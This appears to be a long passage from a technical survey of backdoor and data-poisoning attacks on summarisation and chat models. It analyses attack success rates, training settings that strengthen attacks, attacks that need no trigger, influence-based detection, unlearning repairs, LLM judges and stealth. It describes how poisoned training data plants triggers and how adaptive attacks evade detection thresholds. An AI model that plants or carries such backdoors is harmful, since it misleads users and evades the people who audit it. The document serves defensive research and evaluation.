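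Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an obsolete bird name. The model then adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael on other subjects. This rose to 71.9% when the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names. They suggest that the original examples leave unclear whether the name or the task explains the old-fashioned answers, and that the added examples resolve this by showing the task without the name. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

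Summarisation training sets usually already contain far more clean examples than poisoned ones, so adding more clean examples may not have this effect. But the result is another reason to report both numbers.

### Training and sampling settings

Wang and colleagues found that settings unrelated to the poisoned data can matter as much as the amount of it. One is batch size, the number of examples used for each update to the model. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, average ASR fell from over 80% with a batch size of 1 to under 5% with a batch size of 32. A poisoned example determines the whole update when it is the only one in the batch, but in a larger batch clean examples also contribute.

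Souly and colleagues similarly found that when they put more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor, perhaps because learning it takes a certain number of separate updates.

But larger batches also mean fewer updates. Ten passes over 10,000 examples give 100,000 updates with a batch size of 1 and about 3,100 with a batch size of 32, so some of the models may have learned less of everything. PLBART's clean BLEU at batch size 32 was 2.7, compared with 18.3 normally, so its low ASR isn't evidence that it resists backdoors. Clean BLEU for CodeT5 and CodeT5+ stayed above 17. It would be fairer to compare batch sizes after training the models to the same clean quality.

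Wang and colleagues used a default batch size of 1 because many developers have limited memory and because it gave the strongest attacks. Their results with 20 poisoned examples therefore come from a setting that favours the attacker.

The number of epochs (passes over the training data) had a less regular effect. With five poisoned examples in 10,000, ASR was low for the first three epochs and generally higher afterwards. For CodeT5+ with the fixed trigger, ASR then fell from over 90% after the fourth epoch to about 25% after the tenth, so measuring it only at the end of training would understate how effective the attack had been earlier. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model memorised the five poisoned functions instead of learning to recognise the trigger in new ones.

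Wang and colleagues added one to ten extra tokens to a fixed trigger and found that longer triggers worked better, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, CodeT5+ had an average ASR of 2.4% with one to five extra tokens and 29.6% with six to ten. A difference of one or two tokens had no significant effect. Nearly all the false trigger rates were zero at any length.

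The last setting, temperature, applies when the model writes its summary and controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero the model always takes the most probable word, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 nearly halved CodeT5's ASR for the fixed and template triggers at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. At rates of 0.5% and 5%, ASR stayed above 94% whatever the temperature.

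Exact matching may exaggerate the effect at the lowest rate. If a model had a 95% chance of choosing each of the target's 11 words correctly, it would produce the whole sentence only 57% of the time. Many of the failures would still contain most of the attacker's message, and Target Match could measure how many.

### Which results may apply to news summaries

The effects of batch size, epochs and temperature come from how these models learn and choose words, so they probably occur in news summarisers too. For example, Chen and colleagues' BART results might have differed with more or fewer than 20,000 updates.

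The specific numbers are less likely to carry over to CNN/DailyMail. Its articles average 781 tokens and its summaries 56, while functions in Yang and colleagues' data average 129 tokens and their summaries 11. An inserted line therefore makes up a much larger share of a function than a single name does of a news article. Wang and colleagues cut inputs off after 320 tokens, which would remove many randomly placed triggers from news articles.

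The smallest attack on BART used about 57 poisoned pairs, so it does not show whether 20 would work on CNN/DailyMail. To separate the effect of the number of poisoned pairs from that of the poisoning rate, researchers could train BART on the full 287,000 pairs and on a random tenth of them, testing both 57 and 574 poisoned pairs in each set. If the number matters most, the two models with 57 poisoned pairs should have similar ASRs. If the rate matters most, 574 poisoned pairs in the full set should work about as well as 57 in the smaller one, since both are 0.2%. Each combination would need several training runs.

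## Poisoned summarisers that misbehave without a trigger

An attacker can also alter training summaries so that the model misbehaves on ordinary articles. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) gives the example of a news report about an earthquake that killed at least 47 people in Turkey. The poisoned model's summary mentioned "positive developments" and thousands who "enjoy outdoor camping experiences".

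These attacks poison the training data but don't create a backdoor, because nothing has to activate the bad behaviour. There is no triggered test set, so success is the share of ordinary summaries whose sentiment, toxicity, facts or portrayal of groups has shifted, compared with the same share for an unpoisoned model. The attacker wants a high rate of bad output on clean inputs, which would reveal a backdoor.

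### How many altered pairs it takes

In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) poisoned BART-Large, T5-Small and Pegasus-Large. They used two multi-document summarisation datasets, MultiNews (news articles) and Multi-XScience (abstracts of scientific papers), and trained each model on 2,000 examples. They estimated which examples affected the model most, then had a language model reverse the sentiment of those summaries or add toxic text to them. They altered between 50 and 1,000 examples, or 2.5% to 50% of the training set.

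To measure sentiment inversion, they matched each summary's sentences with sentences in the source and ran a sentiment classifier on both. Reversing 5% of the training summaries changed the output slightly, while reversing 30% had a large effect on all three models. The effect also carried over when they used one model to choose the examples and trained another on them. The table gives the share of inverted summaries for T5 when the examples were chosen using BART.

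| Altered summaries | 10% poisoned | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed, MultiNews | 23.5% | 80.4% | 88.5% | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| Reversed, Multi-XScience | 8.7% | 58.5% | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.5% |
| Toxic, MultiNews | 4.8% | 7.6% | 38.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| Toxic, Multi-XScience | 1.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 63.5% | 83.5% |

A poisoning rate of 20% is only 400 examples here, fewer than the 574 in Chen and colleagues' strongest keyword attack, but the rate is a hundred times higher. The rate probably matters more without a trigger, because training on clean examples then pushes the model to do the opposite on the same kind of article, and nothing in the input distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones.

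That makes the 80.4% surprising. A model that cannot distinguish the articles with inverted summaries from the rest should give the inverted version a probability of about 20%, and so usually write the ordinary one. Perhaps the influential examples have enough in common for the model to recognise similar articles. The classifier may also count some ordinary sentences as inverted, and a row for the unpoisoned model would have shown whether it does.

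The toxic rows also use the sentiment measure, which registers very little at 20% poisoning. Testing only for sentiment would have missed most of this attack, because the poisoned models' summaries averaged 0.5 to 0.7 on the 0-to-1 toxicity scale of Google's Perspective API at poisoning rates of 15% and above, compared with 0.68 for the altered training summaries.

### Four kinds of poisoning and no separate CNN/DailyMail result

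The 2026 study covers nine models: BART-Large, T5-Small, Pegasus-Large, FLAN-T5-Large, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. CNN/DailyMail is one of its six datasets, but every results table shows averages over all six, so the study has no separate figure for CNN/DailyMail. The models trained on 2,000 to 30,000 examples from each dataset.

Thota and Nilizadeh add two kinds of poisoning to the earlier two, and use a separate test for each.

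| Kind of poisoning | Change to the training summary | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment inversion | Reverses the tone | A classifier labels the article positive and the summary negative, or the reverse |
| Toxicity | Adds harmful or profane text | A safety classifier, LlamaGuard, flags the summary |
| Factual distortion | Changes one name, date or number | AlignScore, which estimates whether the article supports the summary, is below a cut-off |
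| Representational bias | Changes how a group is described | One group has many more negative descriptions than another |

The last test is a poor measure of its attack. The attack is partly meant to make summaries show men as leaders disproportionately often, but the test counts only negative or harmful descriptions. A summary that made every man a manager and every woman an assistant could therefore score zero, while an accurate report of a violent man attacking a woman might score higher.

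Measuring a shift in how summaries portray groups also requires an unpoisoned baseline because, as Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) note in *AdvSumm*, language models often inherit biases from pretraining and carry them into summaries.

### From rewriting to copying

Poisoned models also began to copy sentences from the source instead of rewriting them. In the 2024 experiments with reversed summaries, this started at a poisoning rate of 7.5% for BART-Large and 10% for T5 and Pegasus. Both studies measure copying by converting sentences into vectors that represent their meaning:

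$$\text{Extractiveness}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i\,\cos(s_j,d_i)$$

Here $s_j$ and $d_i$ are the vectors for the $j$-th of $m$ summary sentences and the $i$-th source sentence. The score is high when each summary sentence closely resembles some sentence in the source. In the 2026 study, unpoisoned BART- and T5-type models scored 0.68 to 0.71, and the more recent language models scored 0.59 to 0.63. Poisoning raised the scores to between 0.77 and 0.90.

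Some of that rise may come from negated sentences rather than copied ones. After training on reversed summaries, one model summarised a story about stolen books by negating nearly every sentence, beginning with "Thieves have not stolen". A sentence and its negation share most of their words and often have similar vectors, so this summary could score as highly extractive while contradicting the source. Counting sentences copied word for word would distinguish copying from negation.

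On CNN/DailyMail, an article's first three sentences get ROUGE scores as high as those of some summarisation models, so a model could copy from the article instead of rewriting it, and its ROUGE score might not fall much.

### ROUGE when every summary is affected

Thota and Nilizadeh describe the attacks as preserving ROUGE, but neither of their studies reports a model's ROUGE before and after poisoning. The 2024 study reports ROUGE only for edited inputs, and the 2026 study reports only how much its repair method changes ROUGE.

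ROUGE is more likely to detect this attack than a backdoor, because the test set consists of the kind of articles on which the model misbehaves. How much the score falls depends on how the model distorts the news. In the book-theft story, the poisoned model wrote that the books "were not due to be flown to the United States". The sentence up to that point has 21 words and shares 18 of them with the unpoisoned model's 20-word version, which gives a ROUGE-1 of 2 × 18 / (21 + 20) = 0.88, or 88. The two earthquake summaries have 27 and 26 words and share only nine, for a score of 34. Both poisoned texts reverse the news, but probably only the earthquake summary would lose many points.

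Factual distortion is closer to the first case. A model that got one name wrong in every summary would lose about 1.8 ROUGE-1 points on average, if the references contained those names. A publisher with an unpoisoned version of the model might notice the drop, but someone who had downloaded only the poisoned model would see a ROUGE-1 of perhaps 41 and have no reason to worry.

### Finding altered pairs by their influence

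If the training data is available, the defender can look for the altered pairs directly. Thota and Nilizadeh first estimate each pair's influence, which is the effect that giving the pair slightly more weight in training would have on the loss for a clean validation pair:

$$I=-\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{train}}$$

Each $\nabla L$ is a gradient, which describes how the loss on one pair changes with the model's parameters. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. It is too large to invert for these models, so the researchers use an approximation called DataInf. They average the influence over 1,000 clean validation documents and keep the 20% of training pairs with the largest values, positive or negative. They then use the four tests for sentiment, toxicity, facts and bias to decide which of these pairs to flag.

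The abstract gives detection precision, the share of flagged pairs that are actually poisoned, as 85% to 92%. In the detailed results at 10% poisoning, it ranges from 86% for Vicuna-13B to 96% for BART-Large.

| Model | Kind of poisoning | Poisoned pairs in top 20% | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | Sentiment | 86% | 95% | 93% |
| | Toxicity | 83% | 96% | 94% |
| | Facts | 81% | 92% | 90% |
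| | Bias | 78% | 90% | 88% |
| Vicuna-13B | Sentiment | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| | Toxicity | 76% | 91% | 89% |
| | Facts | 74% | 88% | 86% |
| | Bias | 71% | 86% | 84% |

The reported recall of 93% is inconsistent with the study's definition of recall as the share of poisoned pairs that the method finds. The tests examine only the top 20% of pairs, which contain only 86% of the poisoned ones. The 93% may instead be the share found among the poisoned pairs that reached the tests. If so, in a training set of 10,000 pairs with 1,000 poisoned, the method would flag about 800 of the poisoned pairs and miss about 200.

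The 20% cut-off also fails at high poisoning rates. If half the training pairs are poisoned, the top 20% can contain at most 40% of the poisoned pairs.

The standard attack makes this search easier because it concentrates the poison in influential pairs, which is where the defender looks. When the researchers spread the poison evenly over pairs of high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, and precision from 89.2% to 84.6%. Combining all four kinds of poisoning had less effect, reducing recall to 85.9% and precision to 87.3%.

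Other work gives reasons to be cautious about influence estimates. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, found that even advanced methods could not reliably trace a poisoned test result back to the training data responsible. They started from one bad output instead of a clean validation set, so the two results do not directly conflict. Clarke and colleagues conclude from their backdoor experiments that judging examples in isolation can underestimate what a model learns from a dataset. The four tests judge each pair in isolation, although the influence estimate depends on the whole trained model.

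### Repairing the model and what it costs

After flagging the pairs, Thota and Nilizadeh reverse the usual direction of training with gradient ascent, which raises the loss on those pairs:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\sum_{\text{flagged pairs in batch}}\nabla L$$

The parameters are $\theta$, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The procedure runs for at most 50 steps. Every ten steps, it checks ROUGE-1 on 500 clean documents and goes back to the previous version if the score has dropped below 95% of its original value. This check protects against general damage but does not show whether the poison is gone.

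After the repair, recovery averaged 85.3% at a 10% poisoning rate. Averaged across several poisoning rates, recovery for individual models ranged from 83.4% for Vicuna-13B to 85.9% for BART-Large. Extractiveness fell back to between 0.62 and 0.74. The repair lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.3 to 0.5 points, more than twice the largest loss that Chen and colleagues' keyword attack caused.

The 85.3% recovery rate is hard to interpret. It is defined as the share of poisoned training samples that the model has "recovered" from, but the researchers judge recovery by the model's behaviour on held-out documents and don't explain how they match the two. They also use the same tests that they used to select pairs for removal, so a distortion that the sentiment classifier missed in training could be missed again afterwards. A simpler measure would be the share of held-out summaries that fail each test, for the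 unpoisoned, poisoned and repaired models.

Recovery barely changed under the adaptive attacks. In one table, it was 90.5% for the standard attack, 89.2% with the poison spread over influence levels and 90.8% with the four kinds combined. However, the study's main comparison, also at 10% poisoning, gives 85.3% for the standard attack, and its introduction gives 78% to 82% for adaptive attacks. These discrepancies are larger than the measured effect of adapting the attack, so the results can't show how much an adaptive attacker gains.

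Deleting the flagged pairs and retraining gave 100% recovery with no loss of ROUGE. This took 18 minutes, compared with 14 for gradient ascent. Both methods first need the influence calculation, which took another 14 minutes. The time saving is substantial for the larger language models, where each repair took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours.

Even the 100% figure for retraining is hard to reconcile with a detector that misses some poisoned pairs, unless too few remained to affect the model. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of the training data, and the harm persisted after 80% of the manipulated samples were removed and the model was retrained.

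Gradient ascent has a poor record elsewhere. It does not undo the original training, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains, and pushing it too far can damage the whole model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight repair methods on image classifiers and GPT-2. Even when given every poisoned sample and up to a tenth of the original training compute, no method removed all the kinds of poisoning. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poisoning in an image classifier, but not in GPT-2.

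In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make image classifiers forget chosen training images. Most runs either changed little or broke the model, and success depended on knowing when to stop. Highly influential images were the hardest to forget, and no run showed any sign of success on them. Those images were not poisoned, but the finding raises doubts about a method that selects pairs by their influence. Gradient ascent may work better on summarisers because the poisoned pairs all push the model in the same direction. An independent repetition on CNN/DailyMail would be a useful test.

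### Sensitivity to changes in the opening sentences

A user who downloads a finished model has no training pairs to inspect, and filters that look for triggers have nothing to find. For this case, Thota and Nilizadeh make small changes to an article's opening sentences and check whether those sentences disappear from the summary. There are eleven kinds of change, including spelling errors, synonyms, paraphrases and a different order. If $E$ is the share of opening sentences that the summaries leave out, the sensitivity to adversarial perturbations (SAP) is

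$$\text{SAP}=\frac{E_{\text{changed}}-E_{\text{original}}}{E_{\text{original}}}$$

In the 2024 study, for example, an unpoisoned BART-Large left out the opening sentences in 12.6% of cases on MultiNews. After the researchers inserted extra characters into important words, that rose to 81.2%, so SAP is (81.2 − 12.6) / 12.6 = 5.4. On Multi-XScience, the share rose from 26.8% to 79.7%, which gives a SAP of only 2.0. The changed sentences were left out about equally often on both datasets, but SAP is lower on Multi-XScience because the model already left out more opening sentences there before the change.

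In the 2026 study, unpoisoned models had an average SAP of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. At 10% poisoning, the average was 8.2 for sentiment inversion and 8.7 for toxicity. At 50%, it was 10.4 to 10.9. Thota and Nilizadeh report that a threshold of 7.5 detected every poisoned model without a false alarm. A method based on a classifier's stability detected 70% to 82%, and one based on how predictable a text is to the model detected 55% to 68%.

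#### Where the perfect result comes from

The formula makes false alarms unlikely for many models. Since $E_{\text{changed}}$ cannot exceed 100%, SAP cannot exceed $(1-E_{\text{original}})/E_{\text{original}}$. A model can reach an SAP of 7.5 only if it normally leaves out at most 11.8% of opening sentences. In the 2024 study, BART, T5 and Pegasus left them out in 12.6% to 30.8% of cases on the two datasets, so none could have reached 7.5 even if it had left out every changed sentence. The 2024 study counts sets of documents rather than sentences, so the shares may differ a little in the later study, but the same ceiling applies.

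A poisoned model that scores 8.2 must therefore leave out the opening sentences in at most 10.9% of cases. That fits the shift towards copying, but it also means that SAP may partly measure reliance on the opening, which a clean news summariser can also show. The chatbot Gemini 1.0 Pro left out the opening sentences in only 5.1% of MultiNews cases. That rose to an average of 37.0% across the eleven changes, giving a SAP of 6.3, although nobody had poisoned the model for the experiment. Such false alarms are likely on CNN/DailyMail, because an article's first few sentences already make a good summary.

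The chatbot's score of 6.3 would count as poisoned under the study's stated rule but not under the threshold used in its experiments. The stated rule sets the threshold at the mean score of the clean reference models plus two standard deviations, which is 3.0 + 2 × 1.5 = 6.0. The experiments used 7.5, three standard deviations above the mean. Thota and Nilizadeh explain only that 7.5 lies above the tail of the clean scores, and they do not mention testing it on a separate set of clean models. If there was one clean model for each of the nine architectures on each of the six datasets, zero false alarms in 54 models would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 6.6%, the upper limit of the Wilson interval.

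Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would also need known-clean reference models that summarise similar text, because unpoisoned summarisers can be fragile for ordinary reasons. Krishna, Zhao and colleagues found in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise* that input faults such as text-extraction errors lowered models' ROUGE-1 scores by up to 12 points.

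#### Narrow margins under adaptive attacks

Spreading the poison over influence levels lowered the average SAP from 8.5 to 8.1, and combining the four kinds of poisoning raised it to 9.3. In a third test, the researchers changed sentences from the middle and end of the articles, which gave an average of 8.2. They present this as an adaptive attack, but in an audit the defender decides which sentences to change.

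All three averages are above the 7.5 threshold, so the study counts each attack as detected, but an average does not show how many individual models exceeded the threshold. If poisoned models' scores were normally distributed and varied as much as those of clean models, about a third of the models in a group averaging 8.1 would score below 7.5. The introduction reports that the method still detected 95% to 98% of poisoned models under adaptive attacks. With an average of 8.1, that would require a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 0.4, roughly a quarter of that among clean models.

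## Success judged by a language model or counted over several attempts

Some attackers want an effect that can't be detected with a list of words, such as usable advice on hurting someone. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov scored tone with a sentiment classifier, but researchers now often give each output to a general-purpose language model with written instructions for judging whether the attack worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is then the share of triggered inputs whose outputs this judge labels as successful attacks, so it includes the judge's mistakes.

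### Checking the judge against a person

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in chat models through preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. The trigger is an angry remark added to a violent request, and the attack succeeds if the model helps. GPT-4.1 read each request and response and labelled the response harmful or harmless. It was told to label a refusal or a request for clarification harmless, but a warning followed by an answer harmful.

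To check these labels, the researchers drew 200 responses at random from a poisoned Llama-3.2-3B. One of the researchers labelled them without seeing GPT-4.1's labels, and the two sets matched on 197 of the 200 responses (98.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 95.7% to 99.5%).

This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 and that author applied much the same standard to responses from the one model checked, out of six in the study. Other people might judge the responses differently, and an author may have firmer views than an outsider about what counts as success.

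The agreement figure doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake either. Let $s$ be the share of harmful responses that the judge detects, $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, and $p$ the true rate of harmful responses. The measured rate $m$ is

$$m=s\,p+f\,(1-p)\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose 160 of the 200 responses were harmful and all three disagreements were harmless responses that GPT-4.1 flagged. Then $s$ is 1 and $f$ is 3/40, or 7.5%. A measured ASR of 80% would correspond to a true rate of 78.4%, a minor correction, but a measured false activation rate of 7.5% would correspond to a true rate of zero. Dutta and colleagues do not report how many of the 200 responses were harmful or which way the disagreements went.

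The unintended harm rate, their version of the false activation rate, was between 12% and 28% in the main results. It was measured on 200 inputs: 50 violent requests without an angry remark, 100 ordinary requests, and 50 ordinary requests with an angry remark. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 28.1% in a setting where its ASR was 86.1%. A model that complied with nearly every violent request, angry or not, could produce those figures. The main results don't include separate rates for the three groups, which would show how much difference the anger made, or rates for an unpoisoned model, which would show how often such requests succeed anyway.

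### When the judge and a text search disagree

*BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses both a judge and a search for the attacker's exact sentence. Its trigger is the language of the question, such as German. The target output is either an insulting claim about speakers of that language or the sentence "The option is A" in reply to a multiple-choice question.

The judge classed 62.87% of GLM-4-9B's answers to German science questions as insulting, but only 36.95% contained the exact sentence. The search may have missed paraphrases that the judge caught, or the judge may have accepted answers that weren't insulting. Reading a sample of the answers that only the judge accepted would show which explanation is right.

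Elsewhere the judge counted fewer successful attacks than the text search did. When Llama-3.1-8B answered French commonsense questions, 89.24% of its answers contained the attacker's sentence, "The option is A", but the judge counted only 76.43% as successes. The judge therefore rejected at least 12.8% of all the answers even though they contained the sentence. Perhaps A was the correct option for some of those questions, so the judge did not classify the answers as wrong.

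A judge can also give a score instead of a verdict, as in Das and colleagues' experiments on biased chat models. An average negativity of 0.61 does not mean that 61% of the answers were negative, so it cannot be compared with an ASR. Das and colleagues used GPT-5-nano as the judge to avoid scoring with GPT-4, which had written some of the training answers.

### One attempt or any of 32

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same triggered input. The single-attempt rate is the share of all outputs that succeed. The any-of-$k$ rate is the share of inputs for which at least one of $k$ outputs succeeds. Papers often call these Pass@1 and Pass@$k$.

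Suppose that every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a backdoor has a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%. The same backdoor could therefore have an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% in a paper that scores single attempts and 48% in one that counts any success in 32.

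In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report both rates. They trained language models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into assistants that write computer commands. The target output was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The trigger was either a file path containing a company's name or a rare string of symbols.

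The researchers generated 32 responses to each of about 1,000 prompts. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the average single-attempt rate.

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | Single attempt | Any of 32 | Any of 32 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 4 billion | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | almost 100% |
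| File path | 1.7 billion | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 98% |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 20% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 44% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 12% |

The abstract gives the largest model's ASR as roughly 92% without mentioning the 32 attempts. Results also vary widely between runs. With the file path as the trigger, a single run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model could have given an any-of-32 rate of 24% or 84%.

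The measured any-of-32 rates are well below those in the last column. Averaging over strong and weak training runs explains some of the gap, but it also exists within a single run. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, 3.96% of attempts succeeded. Independent attempts with that success rate would give an any-of-32 rate of 73%, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

Whenever the chance of success varies between prompts, applying the formula to the average chance overestimates the any-of-$k$ rate. In that run, all the successes came from a fifth of the prompts, and about 20% of attempts on those prompts succeeded, or six in 32. Further successes on the same prompt add nothing to the any-of-32 rate. Researchers therefore have to measure the any-of-$k$ rate directly.

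Dutta and colleagues report a 75% rate of success in at least one of three attempts for conversations in which the user becomes angry after a refusal. Three independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of success, would give the same rate. But the model sometimes moved from refusing to helping a little to complying fully, which suggests that earlier attempts affected later ones. Readers therefore can't calculate the single-attempt rate from the 75%.

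Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless outputs at random, 38% of inputs would have at least one false success in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by searching for the attacker's command. They used a language model only to check a sample of the commands they found. It judged that 98.5% of the sampled commands from the file-path trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare string would run as written.

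### False activation on different clean inputs

None of Hu and colleagues' fully trained models produced the attacker's command on 300 ordinary requests for commands. When a harmless identifier replaced the trigger in the rare-string test prompts, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs. With 32 attempts per prompt, it appeared at least once for up to 1.0% of prompts, so a paper that counts an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works should count false activations the same way. The unpoisoned models never produced the command, with or without the trigger.

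The choice of clean inputs can matter even more. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trained speech models to write "I am hacked" whenever a particular person spoke. On four collections of other people's speech, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B had false activation rates of 0.34%, 3.8%, 4.29% and 26.12%. The last figure had a standard deviation of 25.4 percentage points across training runs.

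Inputs that resemble the trigger are a harder test. When the target was the actress Naomi Watts, Whisper-medium, another speech model, produced the phrase for 0.8% of clips from other speakers but 10.9% of clips from the 16 speakers whose voices were most like hers.

Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper-medium to reverse the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing words such as "not". This succeeded on 35.0% of suitable clips. An unpoisoned model scored 3.4% on the same test, probably because of ordinary transcription errors. The attack therefore accounts for about 32 percentage points.

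*BadLingual* reports false activation rates for 72 combinations of model, language, task and target output. The rate was at most 1.8% in 71 combinations and 40.54% in the other, although the paper describes it as "basically 0%" throughout. The paper's formula compares the language of the answer with that of the question, so 40.54% may not be the share of answers that were insults. Accuracy on English questions fell by only 4.6 points in that setting, which would be surprising if two in five answers had been insults. Wang, Li and colleagues do not report false activation for their main attack, which is meant to work on any task.

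*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) has a more useful layout. For each model and trigger, it puts ASR and the false activation rate next to METEOR, a measure of how closely an output matches a reference text.

### Few results for large language models on news

Few experiments put a triggered backdoor in a large language model and test it on news summarisation. Four arXiv searches for such models with CNN/DailyMail, XSum or news summarisation found only two such experiments, both using CNN/DailyMail. Three of the searches were limited to 2025 and 2026.

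In *MEGen*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) directly edited a small set of parameters in Llama-2-7b-chat, using at most 30 poisoned examples. The trigger is a word in the instruction, and the target output is dangerous content alongside a normal answer. They tested about a thousand examples for each of five tasks, including CNN/DailyMail summarisation, and reported high ASRs on all five. They measured clean summary quality with ROUGE.

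Qiu and colleagues test for success in three steps: a program searches for keywords, GPT-4 examines the outputs without a match, and people review whatever GPT-4 rejects. This catches successes that a keyword search would miss, but nobody reviews the outputs that the program or GPT-4 accepts. An honest summary of a crime report would count as a success if it contained one of the keywords. Such false positives can only raise the ASR. Qiu and colleagues apply the same test to clean inputs, which would reveal some of them. Reviewing a random sample of the accepted outputs would give a direct estimate of how common they are.

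The other experiment is Li and colleagues' length backdoor. They measure success by an average length ratio, which requires no judge but is not an ASR. In one version, the trigger is the wording of the request for a short summary. "Briefly summarize" activates the backdoor, but "Tersely summarize" does not. A researcher who used the same instruction for every article could miss this backdoor or activate it every time.

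### Using a judge on a news summariser

Suppose an attacker wants summaries to play down wrongdoing whenever an article mentions a certain company. The language model judging the attack has to read the article as well as the summary, because a mild summary counts as a success only if the article is harsher.

The researcher should fix the instruction, the temperature and the other sampling settings before comparing models, and report them with the number of attempts. At a temperature of zero, 32 attempts normally give the same summary, so counting a success in any of them gives the same rate as a single attempt. Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* recommends making sampling more random as a precaution, but varied outputs could help an attacker who needs only one success.

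How much a single success matters depends on the attack's target. Krčo and colleagues point out that one activation can cause a fraudulent bank transfer, while each sentence with its meaning reversed gains the attacker only a little. A softened news summary is more like the reversed sentence, so the main figure should be the success rate for a single attempt.

In an invented example, people label a sample of summaries and find that the judge detects 90% of the softened ones and wrongly flags 5% of the fair ones. The correction for judge errors then gives:

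| Model and input | Flagged by the judge | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, triggered articles | 40% | 41.2% |
| Poisoned model, clean articles | 7% | 2.4% |
| Unpoisoned model, triggered articles | 6% | 1.2% |

The correction barely changes the ASR but removes about two thirds of the apparent false activation. Even without human labels, the researcher could see from the unpoisoned model's 6% that most of the 7% might not come from the backdoor.

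The labelled sample should include summaries from all three rows, since the judge's error rate may differ between them. Labellers should not know which model wrote each summary or the judge's verdict on it.

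## Four meanings of stealth and how each is measured

Researchers call a backdoor stealthy in several senses, and a low false activation rate is only one of them. Jiang and colleagues use the word for clean ROUGE and for Target Match on clean inputs. Chen and colleagues use it for triggers that read naturally and for BLEU scores that barely change. Zhao and colleagues treat normal performance on clean inputs as a separate requirement and apply "stealthiness" only to the samples that contain a trigger.

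These claims concern four different properties, and different people are in a position to check each one.

| What has to look normal | Who could notice a problem | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs in the training data | Whoever prepares the training set | Perplexity filters, searches for repeated text |
| Triggered inputs | An editor or filter that checks incoming articles | Perplexity, grammar errors, similarity to the original, word filters, human spotting tests |
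| Behaviour on clean inputs | Anyone who tests the model | Change in ROUGE, false activation rate, summary length, sensitivity to changed opening sentences |
| Triggered outputs | The reader of the summary | Human spotting tests, quality scores on triggered inputs |

An attack can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose an attacker poisons 500 training pairs so that any article mentioning the village of Ostwick gets a summary with the sentence "All banks will close tomorrow." An evaluation might find the following:

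| Property | Invented result | Stealthy? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A search for repeated sentences finds all 500 pairs | No |
| Triggered inputs | People flag 11% of triggered articles and 10% of clean ones | Yes |
| Clean behaviour | ROUGE-1 falls by 0.05 points, with no false activations | Yes |
| Triggered outputs | People flag 96% of triggered summaries and 4% of clean ones | No |

Chen and colleagues' one-word attack probably has a similar profile. The name fits into the article and clean ROUGE hardly changes, but searching the training data for slurs would find the poisoned summaries, and any reader would notice the word. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's patent summariser had nearly the opposite profile. A positive summary of a patent is unremarkable, but the model's summaries of clean patents became far less positive, which a sentiment count would reveal.

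### Perplexity, grammar errors and similarity

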